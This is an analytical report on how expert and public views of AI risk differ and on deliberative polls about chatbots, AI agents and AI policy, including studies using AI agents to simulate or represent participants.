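Experts are sometimes more pessimistic than the public. In the survey, 61% of experts expected harm to elections, compared with 50% of the public. More of the public expected job losses overall (64%, compared with 39% of experts), but this was not true for every occupation. In both groups, 73% expected fewer cashiers. Experts were more pessimistic about truck drivers (62% to 33%), and the public was more pessimistic about teachers (43% to 31%).

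### A concrete disaster

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's survey of May and June 2026 found the opposite order for one concrete disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts' median estimate was 62%, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

In Pew's survey, by contrast, 35% of the public and 20% of experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause "major harm to humans" over the next 20 years. Pew's 35% is a share of people, so it isn't comparable with the panel's 35%, which is a probability.

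The public's answers to the two questions are fairly consistent. Only 18% told Pew that major harm was unlikely, so the median respondent probably said "somewhat likely", which fits 35% reasonably well. The experts' answers are harder to reconcile. In Pew's survey, 46% of experts called major harm unlikely, so the typical expert was near the border between "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", well short of 62%.

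Experts may have read "major harm to humans" as harm to humanity at large. Someone can expect AI to cause fifty deaths, the toll of a bad ferry accident, without expecting anything they would call major. The surveys also polled different experts, with many policy specialists and economists on the panel, and were separated by almost two years of rapid progress.

Pew's broadest questions also asked for an overall balance. An expert who expects a deadly power grid failure may still be optimistic about AI overall if they expect better treatments for common diseases in the same period. Similarly, most people value cars even though they know that cars kill thousands every year.

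That still leaves the public's 35% far below the 62%. One possible reason is that specialists think of more ways for a disaster to happen. The panel's forecasters most often expected errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. If there are n independent routes to a disaster and each has probability p, then

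chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If five independent routes each have a 17.5% chance of leading to a harm, the chance that at least one does is 62%. Someone who gives each route the same 17.5% but thinks of only two will estimate 32%. The 17.5% is invented and the routes aren't really independent, but people can differ this much while agreeing on how dangerous each route is.

The superforecasters' answer supports this explanation. They aren't AI specialists, and in the tournament described earlier they gave much lower probabilities of extinction than the specialists did, so a professional habit of worrying about AI can't explain their 70%. But they spent more time on the panel's first three surveys, with a median of 90 minutes per survey, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public.

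The public may also expect AI to be less powerful than experts do. In those first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues report, the median member of the public expected AI to score 50% on a very hard mathematics test by 2030, and the median expert expected 75%. The public expected AI to assist with 10% of US working hours by then, and experts expected 18%. People who think AI will do less have reason to expect fewer AI disasters and also fewer benefits, which would explain the panel's result and much of Pew's. But it doesn't explain all of Pew's results, since 40% of the public said AI would be able to think for itself within 20 years, while 48% of experts called this unlikely.

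Low effort is a less likely cause. The panel recruited most of its public members from people who had taken an active part in the institute's earlier projects, and weighted them to match the population. Murphy and colleagues compared members with good and poor forecasting records and found that neither group systematically expected more progress, though this check used the early surveys, which came before the disaster question. Nobody has yet randomly split the same experts and members of the public between Pew's vague question and the panel's precise one, which would show how much of the puzzle comes from the wording.

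### Practitioners and local officials

Other surveys can show whether Pew's gap depends on whom Pew counted as an expert. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 76 academics and industry professionals who work on AI with 212 members of the public. Loakman and Lin collected the answers in 2025 through university mailing lists, social media, Reddit and a site where people fill in each other's surveys. Most respondents lived in Europe, and 30% of the public group worked in technology.

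In Loakman and Lin's survey, 77% of the public group and 51% of the practitioners expected AI to have a negative long-term impact on society, while 10% and 33% expected a positive one. Only 15% of Pew's experts expected a negative impact on the United States. Loakman and Lin criticise Pew for response bias because it drew on a standing panel, but their own sample is far more exposed to it, since anyone who saw a post could take part. Their percentages therefore can't be generalised to all practitioners. Their survey is still useful because it found that practitioners were clearly more positive than the public, even in a sample recruited very differently from Pew's.

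Local politicians' views also matter because they may have to decide how their communities use AI. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. Across the two surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, and 69% expected more misinformation. In their own area, 48% expected fewer jobs and 17% expected more.

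Between 2022 and 2023, the share of officials who expected AI's overall impact up to 2100 to be positive fell from 37% to 22%, and the share who expected it to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for government regulation rose from 56% to 74%. These officials resembled the public much more than they resembled Pew's experts. When asked about making decisions on AI, 52% said they would not feel adequately informed, and 30% said they would. The figures are more than three years old, so they are better evidence of how fast officials can change their minds than of what they think today.

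### Dread, novelty, control and fairness

Researchers debated gaps between lay and expert views of risk long before AI. In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, and risk specialists ranked it 20th. The specialists' rankings followed the number of deaths each one caused in a year. The lay rankings didn't, even though lay people gave nuclear power one of the lowest estimates of deaths in an ordinary year. Slovic concluded that lay people consider more than expected deaths when they judge risk, including how dreadful and unfamiliar a danger is, whether those exposed can control it, and whether the people who bear it are the ones who benefit.

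The AI results are similar, in that the public expects fewer disasters than experts do but worries more. People's own words also fit Slovic's account. Yam told 80,000 Hours that Pew had asked Americans who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why. The most common theme, at 27%, was the erosion of human abilities and relationships, followed by inaccurate information (18%) and loss of control over AI (17%). Only 9% mentioned job losses. Counting deaths and financial losses would miss most of what the largest group feared. Many respondents mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so they had apparently seen images of sinister machines in films decades before they encountered chatbots.

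Control and fairness do less to explain why experts and the public differ, because experts care about them too. A slightly larger share of experts than of the public wanted more control over AI in their own lives, and 55% of experts, against 59% of the public, had little or no confidence that US companies would use AI responsibly. Novelty is also a weak explanation. If unfamiliarity were driving the worry, worry should have eased as more people used AI, but the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited has stayed at about half since 2023. To test these explanations properly, researchers would need to have people rate each AI harm for dread, control and fairness and then check which ratings predict their worry, which none of these surveys did.

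### Do people misjudge the odds?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that lay people and experts think differently but attributes much of the difference to error. In his account, people judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and strong feelings make them focus on the worst outcome and neglect how unlikely it is. They also overlook the benefits of things they fear. He therefore wants governments to rely more on experts who weigh costs against benefits.

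Some of the AI data fit this. The public and experts agree about job losses among cashiers, whom shoppers have seen self-checkout machines replace, but disagree about truck drivers, and few people have seen a self-driving truck. Only 17% of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to make people more productive, which may mean that people overlook some of its benefits. Teachers are a counterexample, because the public expected more job losses among them than experts did, though few people can have seen AI replace a teacher.

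The disaster question is a bigger problem for the idea that the public exaggerates risk, because the public's estimate was little more than half the experts'. Sunstein's theory can explain this, since it predicts that people will underestimate the likelihood of a danger without a famous example, and AI has not yet had a disaster as well known as Chernobyl. But in that case, deferring to experts would make a government more worried about such accidents.

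Calling the public's answers errors also assumes that the experts are right. In the forecasting tournament, experts underestimated how fast AI would improve, but the public expected even slower progress, so it was probably further off. There is therefore decent evidence that lay people misjudge the speed of AI progress, which probably makes them underrate both the dangers and the benefits of very capable systems.

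### Worldviews, among experts too

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, disputed Sunstein's account in a 2006 article with Slovic and others. He argued that people believe claims about danger that fit their idea of a good society. Those who value individual freedom and private enterprise tend to doubt risks that would justify regulation, while those who value equality and shared responsibility tend to believe in them. Experts have such worldviews too, so their agreement or disagreement doesn't depend only on evidence.

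Party is a rough proxy for worldview, and Democrats and Republicans disagree less about the facts of AI than Kahan's theory suggests. Hatz and colleagues found that Democratic and Republican officials expected similar harms and benefits from AI on most questions but differed on policy, with 84% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans supporting regulation in 2023. In Pew's survey of the public, Democrats and Republicans distrusted companies equally. Worldviews may matter more once party leaders take opposite sides, and the parties were already 22 points apart in September 2026 on whether AI is developing too fast.

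The case that worldviews shape attitudes to AI is stronger among the experts. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. Lack of knowledge can hardly explain a 27-point gap between people who publish and present at the same conferences. Kahan has attributed similar differences between men and women over other risks to worldview. But Pew didn't measure worldviews, and the women may work in different specialities or have seen more of AI's failings. Half of the male experts thought that AI's designers take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 27% of the female experts.

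Some of the gap between experts and the public could also come from the experts' gender mix. If half of Pew's experts had been women, with the same answers within each sex, about 50% of the experts would have expected a positive impact instead of 56%, and the gap with the public would have shrunk from 39 points to about 33. Even among women, experts were three times as likely as the public to expect a positive impact.

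### Who gains and who loses

The simplest explanation is that experts and the public face different prospects. When asked whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally, 76% of experts chose benefit and 15% chose harm, compared with 24% and 43% of the public. Experts were also more likely to have used a chatbot (98%, compared with a third of the public). Among users, 61% of experts and 33% of the public had found chatbots very or extremely helpful. The gaps in opinion are widest on work, where AI specialists are in demand and many other people fear for their jobs. They close on elections and news, where AI researchers are as exposed as anyone else.

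Medical care doesn't fit the pattern. Both groups need it, yet experts were 40 percentage points more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on it. Experts may know more about what AI can do in diagnosis and drug research, or they may have more faith in the technology. They weren't complacent about jobs close to their own either, since about half or more of both groups expected AI to lead to fewer software engineers.

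Comparing experts with different employers gives some idea of how financial interest affects their views. Among Pew's experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups were much closer on AI's overall impact, which 55% of university experts and 63% of company experts expected to be positive. A company salary may well affect trust in companies, but it explains little of the 39-point gap between experts and the public on overall impact. However, university researchers also build careers on AI, and Yam pointed out that people who thought the technology harmful might have left the field. If so, surveys of those who stayed would find mostly optimists, whatever the evidence.

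Different exposure probably best explains the gap on jobs, and different expectations of what AI will be able to do best explain the gap on disasters. Exposure, expectations and dread would all push the gap in general mood in the same direction, so these surveys can't show how much each contributes.

### Facts and values

A disagreement is about values if it would remain even after both sides agreed on everything that was going to happen. By this test, the disagreements over disaster, truck-driving jobs and working hours are about facts, and events will eventually show who was closer. Evidence can already help with some other questions. Only 27% of the public thought they interacted with AI at least several times a day, while 79% of experts thought Americans did so. Murphy and colleagues cite a finding that 99% of Americans use products containing AI, such as navigation apps and streaming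 services, every week. Much of the gap between the public and experts is probably about what people recognise as AI.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) came closest to comparing groups that agree on the facts. It surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected annual US economic growth of 2.5%, but the groups wanted different policies. Among economists, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, 37.4% supported a universal basic income and 13.7% supported a job guarantee. The public supported all three.

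This disagreement seems to be about how much security the state owes people, but it may also be partly factual. Two people can agree on economic growth and still disagree about whether a job guarantee would produce useful work. Similar expectations about AI also don't seem to lead to similar policy views. Local officials' expectations were closer to the public's, but they were even less supportive of a basic income than economists were, with 24% calling it beneficial and 58% disagreeing.

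The disagreement over permission to use people's data is more clearly a conflict of values. When Loakman and Lin asked whether companies should be able to train AI on publicly available data without explicit informed consent, 31% of practitioners but only 4% of the public said yes. Better forecasts would not settle whether people have a right to refuse, though they might narrow the gap if some practitioners said yes because they believe asking everyone is impossible.

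On the broadest questions, present data can't show whether the public and experts disagree because they expect different outcomes or because they value those outcomes differently. Whether someone says AI's impact will be "positive" depends on both. For example, 57% of the public and 37% of experts say they are highly concerned about people losing touch with one another. The experts may think this is less likely to happen, or they may mind it less. To find out, a pollster would have to ask both groups how much time they expect people to spend with friends in 2040, and then how bad it would be if that time fell by half.

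## What people say after they have studied and discussed the question

Most of the public has hardly studied AI, unlike experts, who have spent years on it. A deliberative poll narrows this gap a little by surveying a sample of the public, giving them time to study the question, and then surveying them again. The American political scientist James Fishkin proposed the method in 1988. He claims that the second survey shows what the public would think if it could consider the question under good conditions. Fishkin now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which was involved in all the deliberative polls on AI described below.

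If he is right, a minister could use a deliberative poll to estimate what voters might think after a fair and well-informed public debate.

### How a deliberative poll works

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a deliberative poll on how AI chatbots should treat their users, which Meta sponsored in October 2023. Deliberative polls are supposed to recruit at random, but this one used YouGov's opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. YouGov gave the first survey to 16,344 people before they had seen any material. About a third of them, 5,476 people, said they would be interested in online discussions. YouGov invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, which would answer a second survey without joining the discussions.

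On the weekend of 28–29 October, 1,545 people took part. Their briefing, vetted by an advisory committee, set out 38 proposals with arguments for and against each. Participants discussed the proposals by video in groups of about ten. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who stayed quiet and intervened when someone was rude, as a human moderator does in the original format. Each group also agreed on questions for a panel of experts who disagreed with one another. Afterwards the participants and 1,108 of the controls took the second survey.

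The control group is there because answers change anyway, through the news or because people answer inconsistently. The Harvard event on extinction risk had no control group, so nobody can tell how much its audience would have moved without the discussion. With a control group, the organisers can calculate

effect of the event = change among participants − change among controls

### What moved in Meta's 2023 forum

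The table shows some of the American results. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

| Proposal | In favour, before | In favour, after | Don't know, before | Don't know, after | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 44% | 34% | 10% | 4% | −0.97 |
| Chatbots may use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 67% | 78% | 11% | 3% | +0.52 |
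| A chatbot with an entertaining personality should not answer questions outside that role | 43% | 58% | 24% | 13% | +0.58 |
| Chatbots should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 68% | 73% | 10% | 6% | +0.05 |
| Informed users may use chatbots as they like, including for romance | 37% | 37% | 10% | 9% | +0.15 |
| Chatbots may help with a user's human relationships only if the other person knows | 51% | 52% | 10% | 11% | +0.01 |

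Opposition to the first proposal rose from 36% to 52%, and views on romance hardly changed. Much of the new support for the second and third proposals probably came from people who had started without a view. The discussions helped people form opinions. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among the forum's participants and stayed at about 8% among the controls.

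The changes in ratings are smaller after subtracting the control group's. The Americans' rating of the first proposal fell by 0.97, or by 0.595 after this adjustment. The rating from the controls, who had read and discussed nothing, must have fallen by about 0.37, so more than a third of the Americans' drop would have happened without the forum.

After this subtraction, ratings shifted significantly for only four of the 36 proposals in the United States, compared with seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and 11 in Spain. Chance alone would produce about two per country at the usual threshold, so the evidence of a shift is weak in the United States and fairly good in Spain. The largest effect in any country was in Brazil, where the rating of secretly using past conversations fell by 1.15 points relative to the controls. The largest in Germany was a rise of 1.01 points for drawing information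 from the user's national organisations.

Even these figures may partly reflect who attended. Only 39% of the people YouGov invited came to the discussions, while 74% of the controls completed the second survey. In Germany, the participants and the controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, when random assignment should have produced about two such differences. German participants initially rated allowing romantic use well below the controls (3.77 against 4.83), and their rating then rose by 0.53. Some of that rise may have occurred because unusually low ratings tend to move back towards the average.

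Goyal and colleagues, some of whom helped to build the Stanford platform, reanalysed the forum by comparing respondents in pairs. If one person rated a proposal higher than another before the event, did they still do so afterwards? They measured this with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that kept their order minus the share that swapped. It follows that

share of pairs that kept their order = (1 + τ) / 2

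The typical τ was 0.33 for participants and 0.39 for controls, so 66% of pairs kept their order among the participants and 69% among the controls. Random answers the second time would have given 50%. Deliberation therefore reshuffled opinions slightly more than asking twice did, and this held on 41 of 44 questions, but most of the reshuffling also happened without deliberation. This would be expected if many people's answers about AI are unstable to begin with.

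Forum participants didn't become specialists either. The share of American participants who could pick an accurate definition of how chatbots work rose from 30% to 37%. Gains were larger on knowledge of "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots produce, at 16 to 21 points in the three countries other than Brazil.

### Later forums on AI agents

Meta sponsored another forum in October 2024, about AI agents, which can carry out tasks for their users. About 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with about 1,000 controls. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted agents to be open about what they were doing and to let users choose what the agents remember. Participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if users couldn't see how the agents did it. This account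 comes from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, which houses Fishkin's lab.

Support for the claim that AI will make people feel less lonely fell in the 2024 forum. In 2023, support for a similar claim rose by 6 points in the United States, 8 in Germany and 11 in Spain. The countries and the briefings were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a minister can't assume that a shift found in one forum will happen in another.

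In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India took part in an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, sponsored by Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) summarises the findings similarly. Neither gives percentages, so "caution" could mean anything from a narrow majority to near unanimity.

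Fishkin's lab has announced a 2026 round with more companies. It has also worked with Meta to run forums on wearable devices such as smart glasses, involving 300 people in the United States and 250 in India. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that both groups strongly supported giving users control over when a device collects data. American participants preferred to leave decisions about wearables to individuals, while Indian participants slightly preferred that the government set the rules for public places.

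### Deliberation on government decisions

The Norwegian political scientist Sveinung Arnesen, with Fishkin and others, ran a deliberative poll on three uses of AI in the public sector: deciding where to resettle refugees, running a welfare-to-work programme and making parole decisions. According to Stanford CDDRL's summary, participants were more supportive overall of using AI in these decisions once they knew more about the cases. The study had a control group, so it is better evidence that learning more increases support than the many surveys in which people who know more also like AI more.

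However, the experiment doesn't show that knowledge produced the support, because the organisers randomised people into the event as a whole, which also included arguments, other participants and perhaps a general feeling that responsible people were in charge. More information doesn't always make people friendlier to AI, either. In Meta's 2023 forum, participants became more hostile to chatbots that secretly use past conversations. Governments may therefore be unable to win people over to AI through education alone.

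In October 2025 the Stanford lab held a deliberation on the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with systems that make or shape decisions about people, for instance in hiring, health care and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* gives the size of the groups as 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with controls of 273 and 67. If a question divides people about evenly, the smallest gap between two groups that chance would seldom produce is roughly

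1.96 × √( 0.25/n₁ + 0.25/n₂ )

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. This comes to 9 points for the national groups and 18 points for the Colorado groups. Comparing each person's second answer with their first gives somewhat more precision, but 52 people are still too few to show a Colorado legislator anything except a very large shift.

The law has also changed since. According to *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, a new act dropped the specific duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" and relies on existing discrimination law. Companies that use such systems no longer have to write a detailed risk management policy or complete a lengthy impact assessment. The participants' views on those duties are therefore not judgments of the current law, though they may still interest legislators who want to restore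 the duties.

### Surveys with a briefing

A cheaper method has people study a question without discussing it. In surveys by the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland, respondents work alone online, reading a short briefing and rating arguments for and against a proposal before saying whether they favour it. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* presents a series of these surveys, which together covered over 40,000 Americans, with at least 1,200 in each national sample and at least 400 in each congressional district. The topics included AI. Nearly all the questions described bills in Congress or proposals from the executive branch, so the method is harder to use on policies that have not been drafted.

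People who would never give up a weekend to discuss AI with strangers might still fill in a questionnaire, so self-selection probably distorts a briefed survey less than a deliberative poll. Briefed surveys also have larger samples, which allow comparisons between districts. But respondents can't ask questions, and they have no other participants to raise arguments the briefing omits. I expect a briefed survey to be good enough in most cases for a government that wants to know how people react to a bill once they have heard both sides. The three two-sided polls on SB 1047 were a crude form of briefed survey, and their results agreed closely. A full deliberative poll is worth the extra money when the issue is so unfamiliar that people need to ask what the words mean.

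### Who writes the agenda

Participants in a deliberative poll can judge only what the organisers present to them. All the proposals in Meta's 2023 forum concerned the behaviour of chatbots, so someone who thought companies should let outsiders test a chatbot before releasing it had no proposal to support. Organisers reply that independent people vet the briefings and that participants choose the questions for the experts. For the Industry-Wide Forum, the reviewers included two non-profits, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Collective Intelligence Project. Such reviewers can remove false or one-sided statements, but they are less likely to notice a missing topic, and they can't add one if the sponsor has already fixed the subject. A stronger check would be to split the sample randomly in half, give each half briefings from a different rival group, and see whether both halves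 reach the same view.

The sponsors also have a stake in the answers. Meta, which makes chatbots, chose the four countries for the 2023 forum. By the end, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact had risen in all four countries, by 4 to 9 points. These increases are not adjusted for changes among the controls. Chatbot use may also have contributed to them, because the share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys.

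Still, Chang and colleagues published the full tables, including a result that was awkward for the forum's sponsor: in every country, more participants opposed than favoured using past conversations without telling the user. A sponsor's interest is therefore more likely to affect which questions the organisers ask than how they count the answers.

### Who comes, and who persuades them

Only 9% of the people YouGov interviewed took part in the discussions. Chang and colleagues say their weighted results generalise to each country's population, but weighting by traits such as age, sex and education can't guarantee this. Even after weighting, about 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot before the forum, while Pew found almost a year later that only a third of American adults had. The forum evidently attracted people already interested in the technology.

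The control group doesn't solve this problem, because YouGov drew it from the same interested third of the people it interviewed. If discussion moved interested people by 16 points, about as much as American opposition to secret use of past conversations rose, and moved no one else, the whole public would shift by only about 5 points. Fishkin could reply that his claim is about what people would think if they took part, whether or not they want to. That claim is coherent, but nobody can test it on people who refuse to take part.

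People's opinions can also move toward the views expressed in their small group. Goyal and colleagues used an AI model to code 6,232 statements from a 2021 deliberation among 617 people at American colleges, on political reform, climate and the economy. They rated each statement as 0 for opposing a proposal, 1 for neutral and 2 for supporting it. When a group's average rating was one point higher, its members' opinions moved 1.6 points further toward support on a ten-point scale. Among people who said nothing about the proposal, the shift was 1.2 points. The link was stronger in groups that backed their views with examples, while new arguments made no detectable difference.

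This is partly good news, because deliberation should reward well-supported arguments. But the study had no control group, and people who had already changed their minds while reading the briefing would also have spoken more favourably. Discussion doesn't always lead to agreement. In Meta's 2022 forum on harassment in virtual worlds, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions among participants and on only 2 among controls.

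### Whether the new views last

The second survey takes place soon after the event, while participants still remember the arguments and each other clearly. They may return to their old views once they are back with their friends and usual news sources. Fishkin and his colleagues followed up an American deliberative poll from 2019 and found that participants still voted differently from controls about a year later. They attributed this to greater political engagement, so it is weak evidence that views on a particular proposal last.

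How much it matters that the effects of deliberation fade depends on how the results are used. Fading is a serious flaw if a minister wants to predict public opinion at the next election. It matters less if the minister wants a considered judgement and participants have simply forgotten the evidence, just as a jury's verdict keeps its value after the jurors forget the testimony. But if participants change their minds because they have met a better argument, that is a reason to doubt their first judgement.

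### Whether a few people's views bind the rest

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a more basic objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). A random sample represents the public because its members think much as the public does. After deliberating, they no longer think that way, so their new views are not the public's. If a government adopts those views because the panel holds them, everyone else has to defer to a small group they didn't choose and whose reasons they may not share.

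Defenders of such panels answer that people often defer to others, and that a panel of ordinary citizens with no career to protect deserves more trust than most advisers. Lafont responds that panel members disagree with each other. After the American discussions in 2023, 52% of participants opposed secret use of past conversations and 34% favoured it. A citizen who didn't take part can't tell which side she would have joined, and she has little reason to defer to the majority if she shares the minority's values.

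This is a good argument against treating a deliberative poll as a mandate, but a much weaker one against using it as evidence. Lafont herself thinks panels can usefully prompt the wider public to debate a question, for instance by showing that informed people come to a different view from the majority. A government could publish both surveys and the arguments participants found convincing, then see whether the rest of the public is convinced too.

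### Proposals instead of harms

The deliberations on AI are also of limited use for setting priorities because they have mostly asked people to judge given proposals one at a time. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists the lab's work on chatbots and agents, along with a poll in Taiwan on using AI to improve the integrity of information. None of these projects appears, from its title, to compare risks such as fraud, job losses and loss of control. Participants who rate each proposal from 0 to 10 can support all of them, just as respondents to ordinary polls can say they worry about every risk.

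A deliberative poll could ask people to rank harms or divide a budget. The briefing would be harder to write, because it would have to say how likely and how severe each harm is, and experts' estimates differ by large factors. The organisers would have to present the disagreement instead of one side's estimate.

### AI agents in place of participants

Deliberative polls are expensive, and several teams have tried to use AI to make them cheaper or better. The most modest idea is to have an AI system help people think before they meet. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that participants who prepared this way changed their minds earlier, before the discussion, but that their total change was no different from that of the other groups. Their views also converged the most during the discussion. It is unclear whether that is an improvement, since convergence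 can come from understanding or from conformity.

A bolder idea is to replace the participants with AI agents. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this against a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They built 498 agents from real respondents' records of age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The researchers repeated the exercise with six language models.

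Among the real participants who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% initially, 59.3% after they had studied the material and 59.2% after the three-day discussion. Initial support among the agents ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, and after the debates a majority of each model's agents favored halting construction. The models had information about the real poll's outcome, but giving the plant a fictional name didn't bring the agents' results meaningfully closer to the real ones.

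Jang and colleagues also ran the debates with agents that couldn't see what the others had said. These agents ended up within 9 points of the ones that could, so most of the movement had little to do with discussion. The agents were also less likely to accept an argument when it was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label. The simulated debate was much simpler than the real one, which had moderators and expert presentations, and a fuller simulation might do better. For now, a government shouldn't use simulated citizens to estimate what real ones would conclude. Jang and colleagues suggest using them to find arguments a briefing should cover, but haven't tested how well that works.

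In a third approach, real people stay involved but send an AI agent to speak for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. At first, the agents drafted policies in open-ended discussions, but the simulated people they represented were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the first opportunity. The researchers therefore switched to a task with a trade-off, in which the group divides an AI safety budget among four priorities. When the topic was privacy, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

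The 746 American participants tried three procedures. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget itself. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part in person, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. Anthis and colleagues say that sending an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and taking part in person. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, the share is 53%. Participants rated sending an agent about as fair as taking part themselves, and generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately.

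Satisfaction and perceived fairness don't show that the final budget was the one participants would have reached together, because the study had no groups of several humans for comparison. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after taking part in person and 13.9 after sending an agent. Without a group that simply answered twice, it is unclear how much of either change was ordinary inconsistency.

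The researchers did check whether some agents had more influence than others, using 5,947 discussions with simulated people. They measured influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that the represented person wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets, in points)

If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group splits it equally, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, and the similarity is 80. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, as did those that ran on Claude, Anthropic's model.

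In a public consultation, uneven influence among agents would favour people who know how to instruct them, much as template letters favour people whose trade association writes them. Among the human participants, 80% were moderately or extremely worried about such manipulation. Organisers could limit how often each agent speaks and give everyone the same model, but Anthis and colleagues have not yet tested whether speaking limits would even out the agents' influence.

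## How a government could combine public and expert evidence

A government may have polls, consultation responses, expert ratings and the results of a deliberative poll, and still have to turn them into one order of priorities. The usual proposal is to divide the work: experts estimate the harms, and the public decides how much each kind of harm matters. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. A harm's priority depends on facts, such as how many people it will hurt, and on values, such as how much a death matters compared with a violation of someone's rights.
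2. Experts judge the facts better than the public does.
3. Experts have no special authority over the values.
4. Therefore experts should estimate the harms and the public should weigh them.

Asking experts about facts and the public about values is a sensible default. A specialist in network security knows more than a bus driver about how an attack could shut down a hospital, but she is no better placed to decide whether preventing it matters more than protecting job applicants from discrimination. In practice, facts and values are harder to separate, because experts' estimates reflect their values, the public knows some of the facts, and what people value may depend on what they have just learned.

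### How well experts judge the facts

Experts' record on AI is mixed, as the forecasting tournament showed, and experts in other fields often overrate their own knowledge. In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies that tested experts on questions from their own fields. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, meaning that the true answers fell inside their stated ranges about as often as their confidence implied.

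That is a reason to ask many experts, rather than the public, how many people a cyberattack would kill, and to find out which experts give good estimates. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, few people know both AI and the field in which it might cause harm, and skilled forecasters can only partly make up for this shortage.

People who live with a harm may know things that experts don't. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after rain washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto their hills in 1986. Government scientists expected the contamination to clear within weeks because they relied on how caesium behaves in clay soils. In the acid peat of the hills, it stays available to plants for much longer, and some restrictions on selling sheep lasted until 2012. The scientists also ran trials with sheep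 in fenced plots, although the farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when confined. The scientists later abandoned the trials.

The public can supply facts about AI as well as values. A recruiter may know that nobody at her firm ever overrules the software, and a bank's call handler may know which frauds customers are too embarrassed to report. Dreksler and colleagues argue that surveys are especially useful for monitoring effects on people that are hard to measure in other ways. It would be better to have people judge the facts they have shown they know, whether or not they count as experts.

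### Values inside the estimates

The division of labour also assumes that experts can give estimates that contain no value judgements. The severity scale in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks shows how difficult this is, because it puts a million deaths and $100 billion in losses on the same level. In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues concede that the entries on a level may not be equivalent, and that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths. Someone who agrees with that could accept all the study's facts and still think its severity score for power centralisation is far too low.

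The scale's designers decided what would count as harm before any expert gave a rating, and they also included no column for harms to animals or AI systems. When the team asked about risks to the welfare of AI systems, it told experts to adapt the column on human rights. Several replied that their ratings reflected confusion about the framing, and the team left the results out of its main chart.

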